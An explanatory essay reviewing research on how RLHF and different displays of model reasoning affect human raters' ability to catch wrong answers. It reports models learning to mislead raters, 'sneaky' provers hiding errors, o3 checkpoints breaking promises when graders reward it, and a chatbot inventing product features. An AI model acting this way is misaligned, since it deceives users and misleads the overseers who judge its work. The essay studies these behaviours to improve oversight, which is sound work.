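The Belphin paragraph comes from the best-known test of RLHF's effect on human raters, by Wen and colleagues. They used two models that are small by current standards, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Llama 2 answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Deepseek-Coder wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. Raters judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF without knowing which version had written them.

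For the stories, the researchers hired 45 people on Upwork, a site for freelancers, and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who did badly, especially anyone who agreed blindly with the model. Most of those kept were teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes per item. The programs were judged by 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, chosen from 20. They had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. A fully confident verdict paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Altogether, the raters worked for about 150 hours.

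Wen and colleagues trained the story model in two runs. In one, the reward model learned from people who had judged answers and arguments about such stories without a time limit. In the other, it learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This stood in for raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. This reward agreed with individual raters almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters).

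| Training signal | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate (F), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated F only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Each F is based on about 100 wrong outputs, so the rises are uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Raters tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on stories in both cases and spending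 slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what happened to correct answers. Approval is $qH + (1-q)F$ and the error rate is $q(1-H) + (1-q)F$, so approval minus the error rate is $q(2H-1)$, which doesn't depend on F. If $q$ stays the same, then

$$\Delta H = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}}{2q}.$$

The story model was right about half the time, so H rose by about 2 points in the Chatbot Arena run and fell by about 10 in the other run. H didn't change for programs. Nearly all the extra approvals therefore went to wrong outputs, and raters became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

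#### What changed in the outputs

Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One defended one option at first and supported the other by the end, and some quoted passages that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the arguments were consistent, the invented or selectively quoted evidence fitted the answer, and the faults in reasoning were subtler, such as mistakes about what caused what.

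The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, although the model had no access to those tests. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58% of the benchmark's full set of tests but failed the first test a rater tried. The program written after training passed 27% of the full set and every test the rater wrote. The programs written after training were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

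Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness to see whether reinforcement learning alone was responsible. Accuracy improved, and F rose much less. On the stories, raters often chose "unsure", because the training hadn't rewarded convincing arguments. An automatic detector based on the model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs.

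#### What the experiment leaves open about displays

Because each story question had only two options, a model that was wrong both before and after training must have chosen the same wrong option both times. The rise in F on the stories is therefore due entirely to the new arguments.

Hiding the arguments might not have prevented all 24 extra false approvals per 100 wrong answers. No rater in the experiment judged a bare answer, so F without an argument is unknown. Participants approved 54% of bare wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' study and 78% in Kim and colleagues'. If Wen and colleagues' raters had approved 60%, hiding the trained model's arguments would have lowered F by 5 to 10 points. Hiding arguments would also have raised F for the untrained model, whose poor arguments were apparently putting raters off.

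The programs came with no argument, and F still rose by 18 points, so rating bare outputs doesn't remove the pressure. A program is long enough to vary in style, structure and behaviour on simple tests, and training can exploit any of these. Essays, contracts and plans also vary in ways that training can exploit. A bare answer of one letter or one number gives training much less to exploit, because training on approval can only change which answer the model gives, and it favours whichever answer looks right.

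### A flaw in the training setup

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and in about 86–88% of examples they didn't. The reward models scored the question, the two options and the model's argument without the story.

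So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. This is close to the case in the first table, where only the argument can improve. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter to about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the whole story, and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the whole story.

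Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking, meaning a rising reward with falling accuracy, had disappeared even with the cuts restored. That test is narrow, because a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance would also suggest that training was improving the arguments and little else.

They acknowledge that they repeated only one of the three runs and had no human raters, so nobody has measured F for the corrected model. F might still have risen. But even if it had risen as much as in the original run, from 46.7% to 70.2%, raters would approve fewer wrong answers after training, about 20 per 100 questions compared with about 24 before, because the corrected model is wrong much less often.

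The programming run has a milder version of the problem. It truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, replied that common training software also cuts long inputs short and that companies without the computing power of the largest labs may do the same. He said the reward model had no story because real raters can't check every answer against a long document in limited time, as in earlier research on weak supervision. He has a point, since many raters do judge claims about documents they haven't read. But Wen and colleagues' own raters had the story on screen. Their paper didn't mention that the model and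 the reward model lacked it, and readers took the result as a finding about ordinary RLHF.

Raters who had the story and a reason to be careful approved many more wrong answers when the arguments came from the trained model. But it is unclear how often normal training produces such a model, and the missing text probably accounts for much of the size of the effect on the stories. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't identify it. Developers who send raters only the questions that no program can check may have many such questions.

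### Training for solutions that people can check

If training on approval can make arguments misleading, a developer might prefer to train on correctness alone wherever the answers are known. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that such training can leave people unable to judge the solutions (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes, so legibility is checkability applied to the written reasoning.

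The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, working through each question in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still mostly right. Raters then judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. The study had 75 raters (the researchers later excluded four who did no better than chance) and almost 16,000 verdicts on an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions. The raters were slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model than on those from the starting model. The decline was worst on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a human check matters most.

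This training didn't use raters' approval, so the model wasn't learning to persuade. Its reward didn't depend on whether anyone could read its working.

#### A game between provers and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then tried a method that they call checkability training. It uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. Each round has two stages:

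1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and wrong solutions from the starting model and from provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against that verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a high reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a high reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The next verifier then learns from the tricks that worked on the last one. In the terms used for raters, the aim is a verifier with an H near 100% and an F near 0%, even when a model as capable as the helpful prover is trying to raise F. This is a much stricter requirement than a low F on the model's ordinary mistakes.

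By the end, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and raters judged its solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might reduce the tax by leaving one model's reasoning unconstrained and training another model to turn that reasoning into a readable solution.

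The sneaky prover's errors became harder to find over the rounds. An early solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then counts three hours as 150 minutes. A later one calculates how much paint two flatmates need to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet a gallon. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three before splitting the cost. Every other step is sound, and a rater in a hurry would probably approve it.

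Human accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but this result comes from a flawed pilot. Only 10 raters took part. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. If they got better with practice, the pilot understates how misleading the later solutions were, and if they got tired, it overstates it.

In another variant, the researchers trained a prover only to raise the verifier's score, with no reward for correctness. They stopped each round when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added the new solutions to the verifier's training data. With most sizes of verifier, accuracy took longer to collapse in later rounds, so updating a reward model with the outputs that currently fool it helps to some extent. It is unclear whether this also helps human raters, because the only evidence is from the same flawed pilot and shows no significant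 change.

All these methods need questions with known answers, at least for training the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues tested only simple maths. Their training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

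#### Legibility in current reasoning models

Companies now train reasoning models largely on whether the final answer is correct, so the loss of legibility could be widespread. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. They gave a weaker model the opening part of a trace and measured how often it then solved the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th for helpfulness.

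The pattern has exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, wrote the most helpful traces, and DeepSeek-R1, whose traces Palod and colleagues showed to raters, came third. The test uses small language models as readers, and a trace that helps one finish a calculation may still exhaust a person. Roytburg and colleagues also found that the scores of open reward models didn't track how helpful a trace was, so a developer can't assume optimising such a score will keep traces readable.

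### Reward-seeking and persuasion in newer models

Wen and colleagues' models learned whatever their reward favoured. More recent models can also reason explicitly about what will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

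This is hard to measure, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that aims for a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the opposite preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

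The models were checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the later model's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The later checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences on coding style over those of users or developers more often, though the trend varied between tests.

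These graders were automated, all the tasks involved coding, and a released model would also have had safety training. Extending the finding to human raters is a further inference, but a plausible one. When raters judge partly by the justification, a model that optimizes for their approval can gain it by fitting the justification to their expectations, even on kinds of question that its training never covered. Højmark and colleagues note that when the grader is flawed, such a model favors what looks correct over what is correct. A test on ordinary questions could miss this, because the same model would give correct answers and honest reasons where raters judge well.

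Current models are probably much better at persuading people than the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 argued for British policy positions in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, who had time to prepare and could win bonuses. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

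The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited models to human message length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters the researchers had coached in the meantime. The people receiving the messages were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate ($r = 0.05$).

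These people were giving opinions on policy, with no right answer and no payment for accuracy, so the results don't show how many wrong answers a careful rater would approve. The models were instructed to persuade, and raters did not train them to do so during the study. The results are still relevant to RLHF because it needs convincing answers to select from, and current models can produce them on request. A developer may therefore need less training than Wen and colleagues used to reach the lower rows of the first table.

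### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment for someone choosing a display would be to train the same starting model twice on the same questions, once on ratings of answers alone and once on ratings of answers with justifications. New raters would then judge both trained models on questions with known answers. None of the experiments described so far did this, and perhaps nobody has.

The closest study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied what raters knew when they rated a chatbot's advice. The chatbot advised customers choosing between three products whose features only it could see. In one version of the training, simulated customers rated the advice immediately after deciding. In the other, they first saw how the purchase had turned out, for example that the television lacked the resolution they needed. Another language model played the customers and supplied the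 outcomes.

When ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the customers' choices fell, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products lacked. When ratings came after the outcome, both satisfaction and real value rose. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when a model only guesses at the outcome, as long as the guess doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting it.

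Changing what raters see can change what training produces, at least with simulated raters. Liang and colleagues gave raters something that the model's text couldn't influence, much as Kim and colleagues did with clickable sources. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, accuracy likewise improved when the reward model could see the story. A justification is different because the model writes it and training can change it.

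Without a direct experiment, a developer can at least calculate how much damage from training a display could absorb. Let $g$ be the extra rise in F that training causes when raters see justifications, beyond the rise it would cause if they saw bare answers. Assuming that training doesn't alter the gain in H, the rule for showing the justification becomes

$$q\,\Delta H > k(1-q)(\Delta F + g).$$

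Kim and colleagues' figures for explanations without sources are $\Delta H = 0.110$ and $\Delta F = 0.046$. With these figures, if half the answers are correct and a false approval is as bad as a missed correct answer, showing explanations is worthwhile only if $g$ is below 6.4 points. If 90% of the answers are correct and a false approval is five times as bad as a missed correct answer, $g$ can be as high as about 15 points.

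Wen and colleagues' rises of 18 to 24 points are not estimates of $g$, because F rose by 18 points on programs that came with no justification. The difference between the 18-point rise on programs and the 24-point rise on stories isn't an estimate either, because the tasks, models and raters all differed. But the allowance of 6.4 points is small compared with any of these rises, so where the model is often wrong, a developer who relies on a comparison made before training takes a considerable risk.

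## Showing part of the reasoning, or showing it later

A developer has options besides showing raters a bare answer or a full justification. For the Belphin question, it could show the passages about where the Belphins come from, without the paragraph that interprets them. It could show an argument for robots beside the argument for aliens. It could run a second model as the rater's assistant and show only that model's verdict on the answer. Or it could ask raters to judge the answer "an alien race" before showing them the paragraph.

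| Display | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's verdict alone | A quick second opinion | Any way to check that opinion |
| Evidence without argument | Material to check the answer against | The steps from the evidence to the answer, sound or not |
| Arguments on both sides | The reasoning and the case against it | The signal of which answer the model prefers |
| Reasoning after a first verdict | All the reasoning, and a record of what the rater thought without it | The reasoning's influence on the first verdict |

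### Evidence without argument

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested several of these displays on one task. They paid people from Prolific by the hour to judge whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI assistant had already checked each sentence by splitting it into separate claims, searching the web, copying out relevant quotations, reasoning from them and giving a verdict.

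One example in the paper is a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. According to the assistant's quotations, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare these amounts, whereas the whole report includes the comparison, the verdict "accurate" and a confidence of 95%.

Here the reasoning supports the assistant's verdict on a sentence, whereas the Belphin paragraph supported the answer that the rater was judging. If the verdict is "inaccurate", the reasoning gives grounds for rejecting the sentence. A rater who trusts a wrong verdict may therefore approve a false sentence or reject a true one, and Jain and colleagues don't separate the two mistakes. In this experiment, H is the share of the assistant's correct verdicts that raters agreed with, and F is the share of its wrong verdicts that they agreed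 with.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and raters working alone 75.1%, so human help was of little use on most sentences. To find the sentences where raters could help, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached its most common verdict. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and raters did better. The comparison of displays covers these 280 sentences.

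Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, did the rating. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's report, along with a warning that it could mislead.

| What raters saw | H | F | d′ | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 | 69.8% |

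F is 100% minus raters' accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. That accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the evidence. The overall accuracy implies that it was about 45% for the display with reasoning and verdicts. The group without help never saw a verdict, so its F is how often its own mistakes matched the assistant's.

Evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts raised H further, but raters agreed with more than half of the assistant's wrong verdicts, significantly more than with no help. Measured by d′, the reasoning made raters only slightly better judges than they were alone, and it mostly made them more lenient toward the assistant.

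Under the cost rule, the evidence display is better than no help for all values of $q$ and $k$. Moving from evidence to reasoning with verdicts raises H by about 7 points and F by about 19. If the two mistakes are equally bad, that change is worthwhile only when the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time, and it was right less often than that on these 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. H and F would also change on easier sentences, so 74% is only a rough guide.

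On those easier sentences, though, a developer may not need raters at all. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict elsewhere. Accuracy over the full set was 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, against 87.7% for the assistant alone. They chose the 62% cut-off on the same data, which inflates the accuracy somewhat, and some of the raters who saw the evidence had practised in earlier rounds.

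#### Practice and pay

The advantage of evidence didn't last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working alone had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and the assistant's confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Raters could join more than one group in this round, so the groups were less separate than before. Practised raters had probably learned to find the evidence themselves, so the assistant's opinions mostly led them into errors. A display that helps new recruits in a developer's tests may therefore stop helping, or even lower accuracy, a few months later.

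Paying for accuracy didn't fix the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1% right, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Following a line through a maze takes seconds, while checking a written fact-check can mean redoing the search, and the bonus may have been too small to justify that effort.

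#### When evidence is the right choice

Showing evidence without argument is suitable when an outside source can settle whether a factual answer is right and raters wouldn't find that source themselves in the time they have. One way it can fail is that H and F stay the same as with the bare answer while each item takes longer. This happens if raters already know how to look things up or the material is too raw to use. It happened to the group that saw the assistant's search results without the selected quotations. Its overall accuracy was 68.7%, close to that of raters with no help, and it spent more time per sentence than any other group.

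A rise in F is more serious because it means that raters are being persuaded by the choice of evidence. Jain and colleagues' assistant had learned to search for evidence against a claim as well as for it, and a program checked that its quotations were verbatim. Kim and colleagues' clickable sources were mostly reliable too. But a model that picks quotations to defend its own answer can mislead raters without adding any argument, as the Belphin quotations could have done, and RLHF would reward it for picking persuasive ones. Evidence is safer when it comes from a search tool or a separate model that isn't rewarded for the rater's approval.

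### A verdict without reasons

Some of Jain and colleagues' raters saw only the assistant's overall verdict. This raised their accuracy by roughly 7 points or more when the assistant was right and did not significantly lower it when the assistant was wrong.

"No significant harm" is less reassuring than it sounds. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, estimated accuracy was about 4 to 8 points lower with the verdict alone and with displays that gave reasoning but no verdict, and the smallest p-value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Adding the confidence figure to the verdict did produce significant harm, although that figure was honest and, on these sentences, low. Raters apparently didn't treat "62%" as a reason to distrust the verdict.

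Showing only the verdict saves reading time, so it may be worth considering when raters have only seconds per item and the assistant is clearly better at the task than they are. But in that case it is unclear why the developer needs raters. If H and F rise together with little change in d′, that is a sign of failure, and if both get close to 100%, the raters are just copying the model.

### Arguments on both sides

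An early test of two-sided arguments used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now very old. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, and half were true. Each person judged 20 claims with one of five displays. In the one-sided display, ChatGPT gave a verdict with a short explanation, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims. In the two-sided display, it had to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false. As in Jain and colleagues' experiment, a one-sided explanation could argue against the claim.

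The table splits people's accuracy by whether the one-sided explanation for the claim was right or wrong, including for people who didn't see that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
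| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help, while people who read both sides did slightly better. When the one-sided explanation was right, people who read both sides did worse than those who read only that one, because they sometimes chose the wrong argument. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered agreement with ChatGPT's right verdicts (H) by 14 points and with its wrong verdicts (F) by 21. Since 78% of the verdicts were right, two-sided explanations are better overall only if agreeing with a wrong verdict is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Only 16 people saw each display, and each figure in the last column rests on about 70 judgements, so those figures could easily be off by 10 points.

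The Wikipedia passages did about as well as the two-sided explanations on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and somewhat better on the rest. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with a one-sided explanation. Adding the one-sided explanation to the passages raised H by 8 points and F by 11, close to what Kim and colleagues found when they added explanations to sources.

According to their written comments, people went with whichever of the two arguments seemed stronger in 41.8% of cases. That approach works only if the true side is easier to argue. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated "third" and credited Wikipedia, while its argument against gave the correct rank, fifth. Without the passage, readers could not tell which number ChatGPT had invented, and some believed the wrong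 one.

In another 26.9% of cases, ChatGPT failed to argue the side it was given, so both arguments reached the same conclusion and people accepted it. Current models can argue for almost any position on request, so people probably get this clue less often. The 2023 result may therefore not hold for two-sided arguments today.

Jain and colleagues also tested a two-sided display, with one report arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below the group with no help. Neither H nor F changed much, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored the reports, which together were twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides. Palod and colleagues' two-sided display had the lowest F of the five they tested, but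 there were too few judgements to be sure.

Two-sided arguments are most useful when raters can't check the steps, no outside source exists, and approving a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one. If a source exists, showing it is usually better. If H falls a lot and F falls little or not at all, the method is failing because the objections are leading raters to reject correct answers. This is especially likely when the correct answer is surprising, since the argument against it will match what the rater already believes. If neither rate changes, the raters probably aren't reading the arguments.

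If RLHF strengthens the arguments for the model's answers but the opposing arguments don't improve, the case raters see gradually becomes one-sided again and F rises. To prevent this, the model that writes the objections would have to improve at about the same pace.

### Two candidate answers, or a set of smaller questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried two other ways of showing a model's work. Their questions included science exams, logic puzzles, web searches, long stories and transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving its user. They compared the two methods on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was unusually low. GPT-5-mini answered 37.7% of these correctly, and unaided people answered 28.4% correctly.

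In one display, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then gave their own answer. In the other, the model split the question into about nine smaller ones on average. It kept its own answers where it was confident, asked people to answer the rest (about two per original question), and then combined all the answers into a final one. The accuracy figures for this display therefore measure the combined answer, not a person's own judgment.

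| Help | Accuracy where GPT-5-mini was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where it was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

#### Two candidates

Showing people two candidate answers significantly helped them when the model's own answer was right, but the gain when it was wrong could be chance. People took one of the suggestions in 77% of cases when the model was right and in 61% when it was wrong. About a fifth of the suggestions they took when the model was wrong were correct, presumably because they were the model's second choice. People therefore chose a wrong suggestion in nearly half of all judgements on the questions the model got wrong.

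People who replaced the model's wrong answer with a different wrong one counted as mistaken, as on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, so the table gives H but not F.

Xu and colleagues read through the questions where the suggestions had changed the outcome. Suggestions helped most when they told people what to look for in a long text, because checking a guess against a story is much quicker than searching it without one. They hurt accuracy on tedious tasks, where people used the suggestion instead of doing the work. In 15 of the 191 questions in the wider sample, the majority was right without help but wrong with the suggestions, and eight of those were web searches. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

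The equivalent for rating is to show the model's runner-up beside the answer being judged, with a reason for each. This is most promising when the answer is somewhere in a long document the rater has on screen. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT display, which explained every option, is a fuller version of this. Developers should shuffle the order of the two candidates, because otherwise a rater's preference for the first one will look like agreement with the model. The display has failed if H and F both rise, and developers can compare the two orders to see how much of the rise comes from position.

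#### Smaller questions

Splitting the question didn't help overall, but results varied widely between tasks. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose from 45% to 55% on web searches that chain several facts together, and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories. On the story questions, the model answered nearly all the smaller questions itself, so people contributed almost nothing to that gain. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. Each of these figures comes from 20 questions or fewer.

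The method got all 17 transcripts that might involve deception wrong. People could answer only the questions that GPT-5-mini wrote about each conversation. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening, such as which plants to use as groundcover, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people were less prone to overreliance with this method because they didn't see the model's answers. Elsewhere the paper says that people did see them, so that explanation is uncertain.

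The method fits questions that really are a chain of separate lookups. When it fails, H typically falls below the rate for bare answers, because splitting the question has lost its point and even a conscientious rater can't recover it. Anyone using the method should show the original question throughout and let raters add a question of their own.

### Reasoning after a first verdict

Delaying the reasoning doesn't change its content, but it gives raters a chance to think before they read it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes measures like this, which push people to consider the evidence for themselves, from measures that help people understand the AI system.

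Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures on 199 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary displays, the suggestion and its explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a confidence figure. Under the three measures, people either decided first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

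When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with the three measures. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary displays and 27% with the measures. People with no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the measures recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Overall accuracy on this part of the task hardly changed, at 56% with the ordinary displays and 57% with the measures. Since the AI was right three times out of four, those figures imply that accuracy when it was right (H) fell from about 72% to about 67%. F fell by 16 points, but it applied to only a quarter of the answers, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. The measures are worth using if a false approval is worse than a missed correct answer, and make little difference if the two are equally bad.

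Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three measures and found no significant differences among them, so the result doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait. It also didn't clearly carry over to the whole task, which was choosing both what to remove and what to replace it with. Overreliance on that task fell from 30% to 26%, but the drop could be chance.

People found the systems with these measures more complex. Across all the displays with AI help, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who picks a display based on raters' preferences may therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

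The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% on the whole task, while the change for the others was small and not statistically significant. Both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient, so their improvement differed only on the harder part of the task.

#### Later tests

Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In that study, three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendation, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

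Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that an AI had produced for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final assessment, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group clicked to continue. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but the assumptions group did significantly better only than the group asked about changed steps, not than the control group. In their regression, which allows for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, the opposite of the raw figures. It would be unwise to base a rating interface on this result.

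Another approach is to show only part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. It reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions did better than no explanation but not as well as complete ones. That makes sense for a path through a network, which is easy to check once it is complete. Withholding part of a justification that raters could check gives them more work for no clear gain.

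#### Applying the delay to raters

In Buçinca and colleagues' version of deciding first, people chose before they saw any suggestion from the AI. A rater usually sees the answer from the start, so it may already have influenced them before they give a first verdict. When Cohen and colleagues showed students an AI's answer and then its explanation, accuracy changed only when the students saw the answer. For short answers, a developer can get closer to Buçinca and colleagues' design by asking raters for their own answer before showing the model's. That isn't practical for essays or programs, so raters have to give their first verdict on the output without its justification.

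When raters see the reasoning only after judging the answer, they give two verdicts, and the developer has to decide which one to train on. If the developer uses the first, and the reward model also scores answers without their reasoning, training can't raise the score by making the reasoning more persuasive, but raters will keep rejecting surprising correct answers. Using the second verdict lets raters credit those answers, but more persuasive reasoning can then raise the score again.

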